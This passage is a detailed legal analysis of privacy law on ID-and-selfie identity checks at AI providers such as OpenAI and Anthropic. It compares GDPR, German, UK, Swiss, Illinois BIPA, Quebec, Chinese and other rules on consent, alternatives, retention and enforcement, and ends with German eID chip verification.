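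El Cronista's *Multan con más de 90.000 euros a una cadena de gimnasios* reports that Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, fined a gym chain that made face recognition the only way to enter. The consumer group Facua had complained, and the AEPD found three breaches of the GDPR. It set fines of €160,000, then reduced them to €96,000 because the chain admitted responsibility and paid voluntarily. According to Chambers' legal guide *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*, consent to biometric checks is lawful in Spain only if people have an alternative without biometrics.

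The new Spanish guide softens this a little, requiring a real alternative but not an identical one. The AEPD's announcement, AEPD (2026), is stricter about employees, whose alternative must carry no burdens or penalties. This matters when an employer tells staff to verify themselves with a chatbot company, because an employee can hardly refuse freely if the job depends on the account.

Applied to the checks at AI providers, the test gives different answers.

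OpenAI can plausibly argue that a developer who declines its organisation check only misses an extra and isn't penalised. A strict regulator might answer that the developer still can't get the newer models without a face scan.

In some countries, an adult whom ChatGPT mistakes for a teenager can choose between a selfie and an ID. Where the ID alone is enough, the user can avoid a face match, so consent to the selfie appears to be freely given.

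A paying subscriber who must pass a face scan at login or lose the account is in a much worse position, and Anthropic publishes no alternative to the scan.

Vorkul describes the same pressure in another trade. A German woman had sold sewing patterns on Etsy for three years when the company asked her, through Persona, for a photo of her ID and a live selfie. She had earlier sent a copy of her driving licence, which she considered a small risk, but she stopped when asked for the selfie. Etsy cites fraud and its legal duties. Those reasons may well justify collecting the ID, but whether a seller can refuse the face scan and keep the shop is a separate question.

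Users can also withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. The vendor would then have to delete the face templates. The provider could probably keep the result, "verified on this date", because that record doesn't depend on Article 9. The right to withdraw makes it hard for a provider to rely on keeping templates for years to catch repeat offenders, which is another reason to delete them as soon as the comparison is finished.

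### The impact assessment

Article 35 of the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people at high risk, which expressly includes large-scale processing of sensitive data, such as face scans offered to millions of users. The assessment must describe the processing, examine whether it is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks to users and set out the safeguards. If a high risk remains despite the safeguards, the controller must consult the regulator before processing begins.

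Regulators punish poor assessments even when no data has leaked. Biometric Update's *Spanish airport operator Aena fined $11M over biometric boarding program* reports that the AEPD, Spain's data protection authority, fined Aena €10 million and ordered it to suspend face recognition at boarding. The AEPD found Aena's assessment incomplete and too general. According to The Spanish Eye's *Spain suspends biometric processing inside all major airports* (2025), it also concluded that Aena had collected far more data than a member of staff would need, because the system kept the full contents of IDs and boarding passes along with the biometrics.

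Aena is appealing the fine. Aena (2025) says that passengers gave informed consent voluntarily, that it carried out the assessments before the programmes began, and that there was never a breach. The fine could still be correct even if all three claims are true, because Article 35 concerns the quality of the assessment.

An earlier Spanish case is closer to an AI provider's position, because the organisation had no public function. In February 2023 the AEPD fined GSMA, which organises the Mobile World Congress trade fair in Barcelona, €200,000 under Article 35. The fine concerned a face recognition system for admitting visitors to the 2021 fair.

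A useful assessment by an AI provider would give the error rates that the vendor measured on the kinds of document the provider's users hold. It would estimate how many genuine users the check will refuse and what they lose, and list the alternatives considered, with the reason for rejecting each. It should also address users who stop asking sensitive questions once their name is on the account. An assessment of an EU launch is seriously incomplete if the only error rates available come from American driving licences.

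### The vendor contract and the transfer to the United States

Article 28 requires a written contract under which the vendor acts only on the provider's instructions, keeps the data secure, helps the provider answer users' requests about their data, accepts audits, and deletes or returns the data when the service ends. The vendor needs the provider's authorisation to use subcontractors and must bind them to the same duties.

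A processor that decides for itself how to use the data becomes a controller for that use. If a vendor used Claude users' selfies to tune fraud software for its other customers, it would need its own legal basis, and its own exception under Article 9 for any face templates. Spain penalized Yoti for invalid research consent, which suggests that vendors take a legal risk when they treat product improvement as part of the service.

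The GDPR also restricts sending personal data outside the EU. Remote access counts as a transfer, so the restriction applies even to records stored in Germany if Persona's staff in California can open them.

The simplest route for sending personal data to the United States is the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. American companies certify to the US Commerce Department that they follow a set of privacy principles, and the European Commission decided in July 2023 that data sent to those companies has adequate protection. The Court of Justice had struck down two earlier arrangements, in 2015 and 2020, because American intelligence agencies had too much access to Europeans' data. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, challenged the current framework, and the EU's General Court dismissed his case in September 2025. He appealed to the Court of Justice the following month.

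A provider can use the framework while the Commission's decision stands, after checking on the public list that the vendor's certification is current. It shouldn't rely on the framework alone, because the 2020 judgment ended the previous arrangement on the day it was published, with no grace period. The usual precaution is to add the Commission's standard contractual clauses to the vendor contract now, along with a written assessment of US surveillance law, so that the transfer has a second legal ground.

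### Automated refusals

Article 22 restricts decisions that a company makes solely by automated means if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Losing an account that somebody pays for and uses for work might be significant enough, but being refused access to a new model probably isn't in most cases.

The article can apply even when the vendor only supplies a score. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit-rating agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to deal with the person. A provider that locks an account because Persona's software returned "failed" is drawing on the score about as strongly as possible.

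Article 22 allows some automated decisions that are necessary for a contract. But a decision that uses sensitive data, such as a face template, requires either explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest. The provider therefore needs freely given consent twice, once for the face match and once for the automated refusal.

Even then, the user must be able to have a human review the case, give their side and contest the result. OpenAI's rule that staff cannot manually overturn a result is hard to reconcile with this requirement wherever a refusal is significant enough for Article 22 to apply. Anthropic's staff can open the record on Persona's platform when they review an appeal, which is much closer to what the article requires. The AEPD's 2023 position went further. Pérez-Llorca reports that it ruled out biometric entry systems with automated decisions unless a person had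 the power to reverse them.

Users also have a right to an explanation. In February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice held that people can ask which procedures and principles a company actually applied to their data. If the company claims trade secrecy, a regulator or court must weigh that claim. Telling a user only that their identity could not be verified would not satisfy the judgment, but explaining that the software found a mismatch between the birth date on their card and the machine-readable lines might be enough.

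### The best case for the check, and against it

An ID-plus-selfie check is easiest to justify when a provider's abuse systems have flagged an account for fraud and the provider offers the owner the check as a way to avoid a ban. The purpose is specific, and impostors are far more common in this group than in the general public, so a rejection is more likely to be correct. Face comparison is also the most accurate part of the process, so the provider can argue that no less intrusive method works as well, as the new Spanish guide requires. In this scenario, the vendor deletes the face template immediately, the user consents by ticking an initially empty box, and anyone who objects to the face scan can have a trained employee compare the pictures instead.

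In that form the check would probably be lawful. Neither company's published rules describe the last step, and without it the consent is doubtful.

The strongest argument against the check concerns users who are asked for it at login. They have no alternative within the service, so their consent isn't free and Article 9 forbids the face match. It is also doubtful that the face match is necessary. Millions of Europeans carry ID cards with a readable chip, and a PIN can show that the right person is using the card. This method needs no face template and would be more reliable than a photograph of the card. Both companies refuse digital IDs, which makes it harder for them to claim that they looked for a less intrusive method. Many users have no such card, but that justifies a face scan only for them.

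Under the published rules, an identity check at login seems likely to fail, mainly over consent, while a check for an optional feature has a decent chance of passing. In both cases, the easiest improvement is to offer a human reviewer to people who decline the face scan.

### What regulators have decided so far

None of the decisions below concerns Persona, or an ID-plus-selfie check at an AI company. They are the nearest comparisons.

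| Regulator | Company and practice | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | Yoti: face template in an identity app | €950,000 fine; in court |
| Spain | Aena: face recognition at boarding | €10 million fine and suspension; Aena is appealing |
| Spain | Gym chain: face recognition as the only way in | €96,000 after reductions |
| Spain | GSMA: face recognition at a trade fair | €200,000 fine |
| Ireland | Groupon: ID copy to delete data | Reprimand, 2020 |
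| Ireland | Ryanair: ID and face checks on some customers | Inquiry opened October 2024 |
| Bavaria | World: iris scans to prove that each user is a different person | Order to delete some data, December 2024 |
| Italy | OpenAI: no age check on ChatGPT, among other failings | €15 million fine, December 2024; OpenAI went to court |
| Italy | Luka, maker of the Replika chatbot: no effective age check | €5 million fine, 2025 |

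The Ryanair inquiry is the closest match to identity checks by AI services. The airline asked some people who had booked through other websites to verify themselves, and one of the methods used face recognition. The privacy group noyb had complained about the practice in 2023. The regulator running the inquiry would also normally handle a case against OpenAI or Anthropic.

A provider can also get into trouble in Europe for checking too little. Italy's regulator, the Garante, stopped ChatGPT for about a month in spring 2023, partly because nothing kept children out, and later fined OpenAI. OpenAI challenged the fine in the Rome courts, so it is not settled authority. The Garante wanted only an age check, and the EDPB, in its 2025 statement on age assurance, likewise asks for the least intrusive method that works. Collecting passports and face templates from everyone in response to the Italian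 criticism would conflict with the Spanish decisions.

### The Digital Omnibus and biometrics under the user's control

The EU may soon change Article 9 of the GDPR. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify several digital laws. One clause would add an exception to Article 9 for biometric verification where the biometric data, or the means needed for the verification, are under the person's sole control.

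The idea resembles the EDPB's 2024 opinion on airports, which accepted face recognition where passengers held their own template, or the only key to an encrypted copy, and rejected central databases that the airport or airline controlled. Discussing those cases, Chambers lists three conditions for a lawful system based on consent: staff already had to identify people, each person holds the template or the key, and the system is demonstrably faster than staff. Chambers also finds that the EDPB and the AEPD apply clearly different criteria. According to El Derecho, the AEPD welcomes the proposed exception and says it will revise its new guide if the law changes.

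The exception would do little for the checks that OpenAI and Anthropic run now. Persona receives the selfie on its own servers and computes the templates there, so the user has no control over either. Such an exception would suit a phone that unlocks a credential with the owner's face and sends out only the signed result. It might also cover a selfie match done entirely on the user's device, though the provider would then have to trust a result from a phone it doesn't control.

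In *Digital Omnibus*, a presentation for the airline association IATA, Cairney and Jouannin object that the restriction would make passengers give permission again at every step of a journey. They want the law to allow any technology with proper safeguards, as long as people can always choose an option without biometrics. They also say that EU policymakers have so far seemed to prefer the sole-control model. This is useful evidence of the likely outcome because they oppose that model.

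The proposal is not yet law. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that the member states had agreed on their position. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that they want to keep the GDPR's current definition of personal data and will next negotiate with the Parliament and the Commission. Members of the Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the GDPR changes, according to the *Data Privacy Ranking* by the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS. Anyone who sets up a check this winter has to satisfy the current Article 9.

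### Copying a German ID card

Germany's ID card act (Personalausweisgesetz) also restricts copying. Under section 20, only the holder, or somebody with the holder's agreement, may copy the card, and the copy must be clearly and permanently recognisable as a copy. Only the holder may pass it on to third parties, and a company that collects personal data by copying the card needs the holder's consent. A phone photo counts as a copy, and a similar rule applies to German passports.

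Banks can copy IDs because the money-laundering act requires them to. No such law covers AI providers, so they need consent even for the photo of a German ID card and cannot rely on legitimate interests. A German user who cannot log in without photographing their card can therefore object that their consent to the photo, like their consent to the face scan, was not freely given.

The ban on passing copies to third parties probably doesn't stop a vendor from handling them as a processor, because the GDPR doesn't treat processors as third parties. The ban is a much bigger obstacle for a vendor that wants to share images with other customers or fraud databases. The capture software can meet the rule on recognisable copies by stamping "Kopie" on the stored image. It should also let users cover whatever the check doesn't need.

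Section 20 also bars companies from using the card's serial number in a way that makes it possible to link files or retrieve personal data automatically. A provider that stored a keyed hash of a German card's number to limit each person to one account would be linking registrations, so the hash could well be unlawful. Computing the hash from the name, birth date and place of birth avoids the serial number, but two people would occasionally have the same hash, and anyone who changed their name would get a new one.

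The act is much friendlier to the card's electronic functions, including reading the chip at a counter, than to photographs of the card.

### How the United Kingdom and Switzerland differ

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since amended it, most recently through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The act created a list of "recognised" legitimate interests, including preventing crime, that a company no longer has to weigh against the user's interests, though the processing must still be necessary. This change makes the British test somewhat easier to pass for an ID photo in a fraud case.

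Face templates remain sensitive data, and explicit consent is still the usual exception to the ban on processing them. British law has another exception for preventing unlawful acts, but it applies only where asking for consent would defeat the purpose, and a provider that openly asks a user for a selfie can hardly claim that. In February 2024 the British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, ordered Serco Leisure to stop using face recognition and fingerprints to record the attendance of more than 2,000 employees. The company had not offered staff a real alternative such as ID cards.

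The 2025 act also relaxed the limits on automated decisions, except where the decision relies on sensitive data. The lighter British rules can apply if a provider's software refuses somebody because the document looks false, but the stricter rules apply if it refuses them because the faces don't match. A provider needs to record which step failed so that it knows which rules to follow.

Switzerland's revised Federal Act on Data Protection, in force since September 2023, lets private companies process personal data without a legal basis as long as they respect the general principles, including proportionality and transparency. They need a justification, such as consent or an overriding interest, if they breach those principles, ignore a person's objection, or disclose sensitive data to third parties. Biometric data that uniquely identify someone are sensitive, and where consent is the justification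 for using them, it must be explicit. A company therefore needs a justification for a disproportionate face scan, but Swiss law doesn't ban the processing of such data by default, as Article 9 of the GDPR does.

Automated refusals are legal in Switzerland too, but the company has to tell people that software made the decision and, on request, let them state their view and have a human review it. Swiss courts can fine the responsible individuals up to 250,000 francs for certain deliberate breaches, while GDPR fines fall mainly on companies. Britain and Switzerland each have their own addition to the Data Privacy Framework for data sent to the United States, so a vendor's EU certification doesn't automatically cover British or Swiss users.

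## What privacy law requires in the United States, Canada, China and elsewhere

People across the European Union can rely on the GDPR if they object to a face scan. The United States has no general federal privacy law for companies, so protection can depend on the state. In Illinois, people can sue a company that computes a face template without their written agreement, while in Texas only the state's attorney general can sue. Someone asked for a selfie mostly needs to know whether the company must get their consent, whether it must offer another way to verify, how long it may keep the data, and who can sue if it breaks the rules.

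In most of these places, the strictest rules apply to the face template. Illinois law, for example, covers a scan of "face geometry" but excludes photographs. The exclusion doesn't exempt an ID-plus-selfie check, because the software measures the face in each photograph. A federal judge rejected the ID vendor Onfido's argument that scans made from photographs fall outside the law. Software that only estimates age may fall outside it, because a federal appeals court in California held in 2024 that the Illinois law doesn't cover face data that cannot identify anyone.

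### Consent before the scan

Illinois requires the most formal consent. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008), usually shortened to BIPA, a private company has to do three things before it obtains a scan of someone's face:

1. It tells the person in writing that it is collecting or storing the scan.
2. It tells them in writing the specific purpose, and how long it will store and use the scan.
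3. It receives a written release, meaning the person's informed written consent.

Since August 2024 an electronic signature has counted as a release, so ticking a box below a clear notice should be enough. The second step, which includes telling users how long their scan will be stored, is harder for identity checks because Persona's notice leaves the retention period for face templates to the provider's instructions. A user who doesn't know those instructions can argue that nobody told them the storage period.

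It is less clear whether the AI provider needs its own release when the vendor computes and keeps the templates. Mayer Brown's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Does Not Reach Biometric Data That Remains* (2026) analyses a recent ruling, *G.T. v. Samsung*, from the federal appeals court that covers Illinois. The court held that a company collects or possesses biometric data only if it has some control over them. Samsung's photo app had grouped pictures by face, but the templates stayed on the owners' phones, and the plaintiffs alleged no facts showing that Samsung could see, change or use them. A selfie check that ran entirely on the user's phone might escape BIPA in the same way, but Persona's checks don't, because it makes the comparison on its own servers.

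The same test affects providers. OpenAI can point out that it never receives the images from age checks. Anthropic is more exposed because it sets the rules for the data and its staff can open the records. The court gave little weight to Samsung's general statement that it "may collect" biometrics, but Anthropic's privacy policy is more specific. According to Biometric Update, the policy lists facial geometry templates, depending on the method, among the "data we will collect". A provider can avoid the argument by using one release that names both itself and the vendor.

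Texas also requires a company to inform people and get their consent before it captures face geometry for a commercial purpose, but the consent needn't be in writing. An amendment that took effect in January 2026 exempts AI systems that a company develops or deploys to prevent fraud, identity theft or security incidents, among other things. A vendor can argue that the exemption covers face-matching software, which looks like a strong argument for a check meant to catch impostors and a weaker one for a check meant to limit each person to one account.

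Washington State's 2017 biometric law excludes data generated from photographs, so it gives little protection to people who submit selfies. The state's My Health My Data Act of 2023 treats a picture of a face as health data if software can extract a template from it. A company needs consent unless the picture is necessary for something the person asked for. The act also has an exception for preventing fraud, but the company must prove that it applies.

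Since July 2025, Colorado has required companies to get consent for biometric identifiers, even companies too small for the rest of the state's privacy act to cover.

Section 44 of Quebec's information technology law bars companies from using biometrics to verify or confirm someone's identity without that person's express consent, according to the law firm Dentons. The law firm Gowling WLG contrasts this with Quebec's general privacy law, which lets a company presume consent when it uses data for the main purposes it announced at collection. The section 44 rule covers one-to-one comparisons as well as searches for a face among many, according to *Biométrie* (2022), a guide by the provincial regulator, the Commission d'accès à l'information. It therefore applies to matching a selfie with a passport.

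Quebec's privacy regulator says that a company may collect only the information it needs, even if people consent to more. The problem a company wants to solve by scanning faces must be real and important, and the scan must be proportionate to it. Illinois has no such test, so a company there can scan faces for a trivial reason if people sign a proper release.

A company in Quebec must declare its plans to the regulator before it uses biometrics to check anyone's identity. It must declare any new database of face templates or other biometric data at least 60 days before putting it into service. Since September 2023, it has also needed a privacy impact assessment for any new system of this kind.

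In February 2025, Quebec's privacy regulator rejected a plan by Metro, a grocery chain, to use face recognition to spot people who had been involved in shoplifting or fraud in its shops (Commission d'accès à l'information, 2025). The decision came about five months after the case began. Metro had argued that section 44 did not apply, but the regulator decided that it did and rejected the project because shoppers would not have given express consent, according to Mondaq's *Québec's Commission de l'accès à l'information adopts a broad and liberal interpretation*. An AI provider is in a better position than Metro because it can ask each user directly, but the regulator can evidently stop a system before anyone uses it.

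Elsewhere in Canada, the federal private-sector privacy law requires meaningful consent, and companies may not make a service conditional on more data than they need for a stated, legitimate purpose. Alberta and British Columbia have their own general privacy laws.

China and South Korea require separate consent for face data, which means that the company can't bundle that consent with the general terms. Australia requires consent to collect a face template, and the company must also reasonably need the template.

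Brazil's data protection law treats biometric data as sensitive but lets a company process it without consent to prevent fraud when identifying people or authenticating their registration in electronic systems. An ID-plus-selfie check closely fits that description. The company still has to show that the scan is necessary and that the person's rights don't outweigh it.

India's 2011 rules require written consent for biometric data and let a company withhold the service from someone who refuses. The 2023 data protection act will replace them, and its consent duties start in May 2027 under the timetable the government published in November 2025. The new act has no separate category for biometrics, so a face template made from a selfie will have the same protection as an email address.

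### Another way to pass

BIPA doesn't require companies to offer an alternative to the scan, so a company can refuse service to an Illinois user who won't sign the release. The act's definition of a written release includes one that an employee signs as a condition of employment, which European regulators would be unlikely to accept as free consent.

In Colorado, a company cannot refuse a service because someone declines a biometric scan, unless the scan is necessary to provide the service. To require one, an AI provider would have to argue that the particular model or feature is too dangerous to offer to people whose identity it hasn't confirmed. Even then, the scan may not be necessary, because a trained employee could often compare a selfie with the ID photo by eye.

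In Quebec, a company that verifies identity by face scan must also offer another method. Osler's *La Commission d'accès à l'information du Québec maintient la sévérité des exigences* attributes this duty to how the regulator has always interpreted the information technology law. By its own terms, the regulator's guide has no legal force, so a company could challenge the interpretation in court. Until a challenge succeeds, a provider that offers Quebec users only a face scan risks being ordered to stop.

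China's Cybersecurity Law requires companies that run messaging or publishing services, among others, to obtain users' real identity information, and forbids them to serve people who won't provide it. Rules in force since January 2023 extend the duty to services that generate text, images, audio or video with AI. Companies can check a user's identity through a mobile phone number, an ID number, a business registration code or the state-run network ID. Users who fail the check may not publish through the service.

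Chatbot users in China don't usually have to photograph a document. Phone companies register every SIM card in the owner's name and have scanned the faces of new customers since December 2019, so a chatbot that verifies a phone number by text message relies on the phone company's identity check. The user gives the chatbot company little new data, but the police can trace the account through the phone company, which makes an anonymous account very difficult to get.

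China's rules on face recognition, which took effect on 1 June 2025, bar a company from making it the only way to verify someone if another method can achieve the same purpose. The company must offer a reasonable and convenient alternative to anyone who declines, unless the state has made other provisions. Since August 2021, Chinese courts have generally not let a company rely on consent to face processing that it obtained by refusing service, unless the scan was necessary for that service.

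Chinese users generally cannot refuse to be identified, but they can usually refuse a face scan. In most US states, no law requires a chatbot company to learn its users' names, but a company that chooses to scan faces doesn't have to offer an alternative.

Australia and India have narrower rules on alternatives, which cover ID rather than faces. Under Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s, a platform may ask for a government ID only if it also offers a reasonable alternative. That rule doesn't cover chatbots that aren't social media services. In India, a company that uses Aadhaar, the national biometric ID system, to authenticate someone must tell them about other means of identification and cannot deny them service for refusing to use Aadhaar.

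### How long a company may keep the data

Under BIPA, a company that holds biometric data must publish a retention schedule. It must destroy the data once it has fulfilled its initial purpose for collecting them, or within three years of the person's last interaction with the company, whichever comes first. Persona's three-year limit reflects only the second deadline, and the first often comes much earlier.

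If the purpose is to compare one selfie with one passport, that purpose ends within minutes. A provider that instructs Persona to keep the templates for longer needs another purpose, disclosed to the user at the start, such as recognising a banned person who tries to register again. A retention schedule that only repeats the three-year limit is therefore a warning sign.

Texas requires companies to destroy the data within a reasonable time, and at most a year after the purpose for collecting it expires. Colorado requires deletion at the earliest of three dates: when the company has achieved the original purpose, 24 months after the person's last interaction, or 45 days after the company finds that it no longer needs the data, which it must review at least once a year. The 24-month limit probably explains why Persona applies a two-year limit to Colorado residents instead of three.

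Quebec requires a company to destroy the biometric record as soon as it has verified the person's identity, or when the reason for verifying it no longer exists. China limits storage to the minimum time necessary. Neither sets a number of days. China's rules also require companies to keep face data on the device that captured it and not send it over the internet, unless the person separately consents or a law provides otherwise. A company that stores the face data of 100,000 people must register with the provincial internet regulator.

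These limits cover face data, while the ID photo often falls only under general privacy law. South Korea, however, bars companies from collecting the 13-digit registration number on residents' ID cards without specific legal authority, even if the holder agrees. A provider that accepts photos of these cards should have the capture software cover the number before storing or sending the picture.

### Who can sue in Illinois

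Unlike most other American biometric laws, BIPA lets people sue a company that violates their rights under it. The Illinois Supreme Court held in 2019 that the person doesn't have to show any further harm. A winner can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation, $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or their actual loss if it is greater, plus lawyers' fees. A court can also order the company to change its practice.

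People have obtained more than $800 million in settlements from Meta, Google and TikTok alone, according to *Navigating the Financial-Institution Exemption under the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act* (Lopez and Hasan, 2026). Before August 2024, Illinois courts treated every scan as a separate violation, so a company that scanned its staff twice a day could owe more than it was worth. The legislature then limited each person to one recovery if a company repeatedly collects the same data by the same method. A similar limit applies to repeated disclosures to the same recipient, but disclosures to two recipients can still count as two violations.

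The 2024 amendment also covers older cases, at least in federal court. In *Clay v. Union Pacific*, decided on 1 April 2026, the Seventh Circuit reasoned that the legislature had changed only the section on damages, not the duties the law imposes (Sidley, *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively*, 2026). Illinois state courts don't have to follow that decision.

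The amendment has less effect on one-time ID checks than on apps that scan the same face every week, because most users of a one-time check are scanned only once or twice. A provider with 10,000 Illinois users and no valid release could still face a claim for $10 million, or $50 million if a court found it reckless.

ID vendors have already paid to settle claims that they collected biometric data without proper consent. Onfido, now part of Entrust, agreed to pay $28.5 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *ID Verifier Onfido to Pay $28.5 Million Over Biometric Claims* (2023). The plaintiffs had uploaded photos of themselves and their Illinois IDs to the apps of companies that used Onfido. Biometric Update's *Rebuffed on arbitration, Onfido calls it quits in BIPA lawsuit* reports that two judges had refused to send the case to private arbitration, and that Veriff had earlier settled for $4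 million and Jumio for $7 million.

Onfido's settlement was to give $15.7 million to people who verified through a financial institution and $12.8 million to everybody else (Orrick, 2023). The first group would probably lose today because BIPA exempts financial institutions, and in *Cisneros v. Nuance* (28 August 2026) the appeals court extended the exemption to a vendor that checked the voices of a broker's customers. The court relied on a Federal Reserve rule that treats authenticating people as an activity closely related to banking (LAW.co, *Norma Cisneros v. Nuance Communications, Inc*, 2026).

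The court exempted Nuance only to the extent that it authenticated the broker's customers in financial transactions, which is different from an ID check for a chatbot. The Federal Reserve's rule also mentions "nonfinancial transactions", so a vendor like Persona may try to claim the exemption for all its work. In 2020 another federal court refused, at an early stage, to exempt an entertainment software firm that held employees' fingerprints. As Lopez and Hasan point out, Illinois's own courts could still read the exemption narrowly. An AI company that relied on the exemption would be taking a considerable risk.

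People can also sue the company that uses a verification vendor instead of the vendor itself. Walmart used Persona to check the faces of its delivery drivers when they joined and periodically afterwards. One driver claimed that Walmart had not obtained informed consent, and Walmart settled on undisclosed terms, according to Biometric Update's *Illinois' biometric data privacy lawsuit merry-go-round keeps spinning*. The settlement doesn't show whether the face checks broke the law.

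According to the same article, a company that makes users give up class actions, as Persona does in its US terms, can face thousands of individual claims instead. In March 2024, nearly 8,000 people filed individual arbitration demands against the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase over its ID checks, and more than 2,500 others did so a month later. The plaintiffs say they paid their arbitration fees and Coinbase refused to pay its share. The arbitrator closed the cases, and the plaintiffs went to court, although the arbitration clause was meant to keep such disputes out of court.

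Chatbot companies are now being sued over biometric privacy too. In October 2026 an Illinois resident sued, claiming that the chatbot Grok collected and kept faceprints without written consent, according to MediaPost's *Grok Sued Over Biometric Privacy* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *HB2838* would loosen the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) for "security purposes", but it went back to the House Rules Committee in March 2026, so companies can't count on it becoming law.

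### Enforcement elsewhere

In Texas only the attorney general can enforce the biometric law, but penalties can reach $25,000 per violation, and Meta agreed in 2024 to pay the state $1.4 billion over face recognition in photographs. Colorado also leaves enforcement to public officials. Washington residents can sue under the My Health My Data Act, but they have to prove an injury to their business or property, which may be difficult for someone who has only sent in a selfie.

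The Federal Trade Commission can act nationwide against unfair or deceptive practices. It warned in a 2023 policy statement that companies could break the law by collecting biometric data secretly, ignoring foreseeable harm or exaggerating their software's accuracy. Later that year it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years, after the company's system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. In 2024 it acted against IntelliVision over claims that its face recognition software was free of racial and gender bias.

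For ID checks, the commission's power matters most when a company breaks a promise. If a provider says its vendor deletes selfies within seven days but the vendor keeps them for a year, the provider has probably deceived its users, even if their state has no biometric law. Users can complain to the commission but cannot sue under its statute.

Quebec's regulator can suspend or prohibit a biometric database and order a company to destroy it. Serious violations of the province's private-sector privacy law can also lead to fines of up to C$25 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. People harmed by an intentional or grossly negligent violation can claim punitive damages of at least C$1,000. In China, fines can reach 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover, and users can claim damages unless the company proves that it was not at fault.

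### The answers side by side

| Place | Consent to a face match | Another way to pass | Limit on keeping face data | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Written release | Not required | Purpose met, at most 3 years from last interaction | Any affected person |
| Texas | Yes; exception for anti-fraud AI | Not required | 1 year after purpose expires | Attorney general |
| Washington | Yes, with exceptions | Not required | No fixed period; deletion on request | Attorney general; people with a financial injury |
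| Colorado | Yes | Required unless the scan is necessary | Purpose met, at most 24 months from last interaction | Attorney general, district attorneys |
| Quebec | Express | Required, in the regulator's reading | Purpose met | Regulator; affected people |
| China | Separate | Required if another method works | Minimum necessary time | Regulators; affected people |
| Brazil | Not needed to prevent fraud at registration | No general rule | Purpose met | Regulator; affected people |
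| India, until May 2027 | Written | Only for Aadhaar | No longer than needed | Affected people who suffer a loss |
| South Korea | Separate | No general rule | Purpose met | Regulator; affected people |
| Australia | Yes | Only on social media, for ID | No longer needed | Regulator; people whose privacy a company seriously invades |

### One check in Illinois, Quebec and China

Suppose an AI company wants to verify the identity of everyone who applies to use its most capable model. Each applicant photographs a passport or ID card and takes a selfie. A vendor compares the faces on servers in the United States, keeps the pictures and face templates for a year, and tells the company whether the applicant passed. Anyone who declines the selfie cannot use the model. The company has 2,000 applicants in each jurisdiction.

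In Illinois, the company can keep its verification process if it changes the paperwork. Before the camera opens, it needs to show a notice that names the company and the vendor and states the purpose and retention period, with a place to sign or a box to tick below. It also needs a public retention schedule. The one-year retention period is the main problem, because the face comparison finishes almost immediately. The vendor should delete the templates right after the comparison, unless the company needs to search for repeat faces and has told users that it will. If the company scanned all 2,000 people without a release, they could claim $2 million for negligence or $10 million for recklessness.

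In Quebec, the company has to start earlier and may have to drop the scan. It must write a privacy impact assessment explaining why it can't protect the model some other way, and declare the system to the regulator. Keeping templates for a year would probably create a biometric database, which the company would have to declare 60 days before launch. Deleting them immediately is simpler and fits the law better. The company must also offer people who refuse the selfie another way to verify their identity, such as a video call with a trained employee, and can't treat them worse for choosing it.

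A company that offers the same model in China must first meet the rules for launching a generative AI service there, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic tries to do. It must verify its users' real identities but can do so through their phone numbers, so it would struggle to justify requiring the passport photo and the selfie. If it kept the selfie as an option, it would need separate consent to process users' faces and to send the data abroad, a short retention period, and a convenient alternative. Because it would be sending 2,000 people's sensitive data to American servers, it would also need either a government-approved standard contract with the vendor or a certification. It could avoid needing the contract or certification by storing the data in China, provided the vendor's staff in America could not open the records.

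## Checking a national ID card at a counter or with a card reader

A chip in an ID card can prove that the card is genuine and pass on the holder's details, so nobody has to judge a photograph of the card. Germany is a useful example because its law lets private companies use the chip. The holder can read the card at home with a PIN, or hand it over at a counter, where staff compare the holder's face with the photo by eye. The German post office also identifies people for companies by inspecting their documents. All of these methods work without a face template or a smartphone.

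Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic accepts any of these methods, so most of what follows describes what an AI provider could offer in Germany and what a user who objects to a face scan could reasonably ask for.

### Reading the card at home

Germans have carried ID cards with a contactless chip since November 2010, according to the *Handbuch Personalausweis*, the German interior ministry's guide for the offices that issue the cards. The card's online function sends some of the data on the chip to a company or public office. To use it, the holder needs a card with the function switched on, a six-digit PIN they have chosen, suitable software and a device that can read the chip.

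The usual software is AusweisApp, which the federal government provides for free and the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) regularly tests. A phone can read the card, but AusweisApp's press kit also lists a USB card reader, which costs a few tens of euros. With a USB reader, the whole process takes place on a desktop computer. The user has to start AusweisApp before clicking the link on the website, or nothing will happen.

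The check then runs in five steps:

1. The website asks for identification and hands over to AusweisApp. The user can see which company is asking, whether the state has authorised it, and which data it wants.
2. The user puts the card on the reader and types the PIN. The software and the chip use the PIN to set up an encrypted connection without ever sending it. Somebody who recorded the radio signal could not find the PIN by trying all million combinations on the recording.
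3. The service presents an authorisation certificate. The chip checks that the certificate goes back to the state's root certificate and that the service holds the matching secret key. If either test fails, the chip releases nothing.
4. The chip proves that it is genuine by using a secret key that never leaves it. The service's server checks the state's signature on the matching public key. Many cards share the same key, so this step does not reveal which card is on the reader.
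5. The server reads the permitted data, and checks whether the card has expired or the holder has reported it lost.

The BSI's technical guideline TR-03110 specifies the cryptography for steps 2 to 4, under the names PACE, Terminal Authentication and Chip Authentication. Margraf's *Der elektronische Identitätsnachweis* explains that the chip and the server authenticate each other. A photo check has no mutual authentication, so a fraudulent website can collect pictures of passports as easily as a real one. It cannot read a German ID card, because the chip rejects any server without a certificate.

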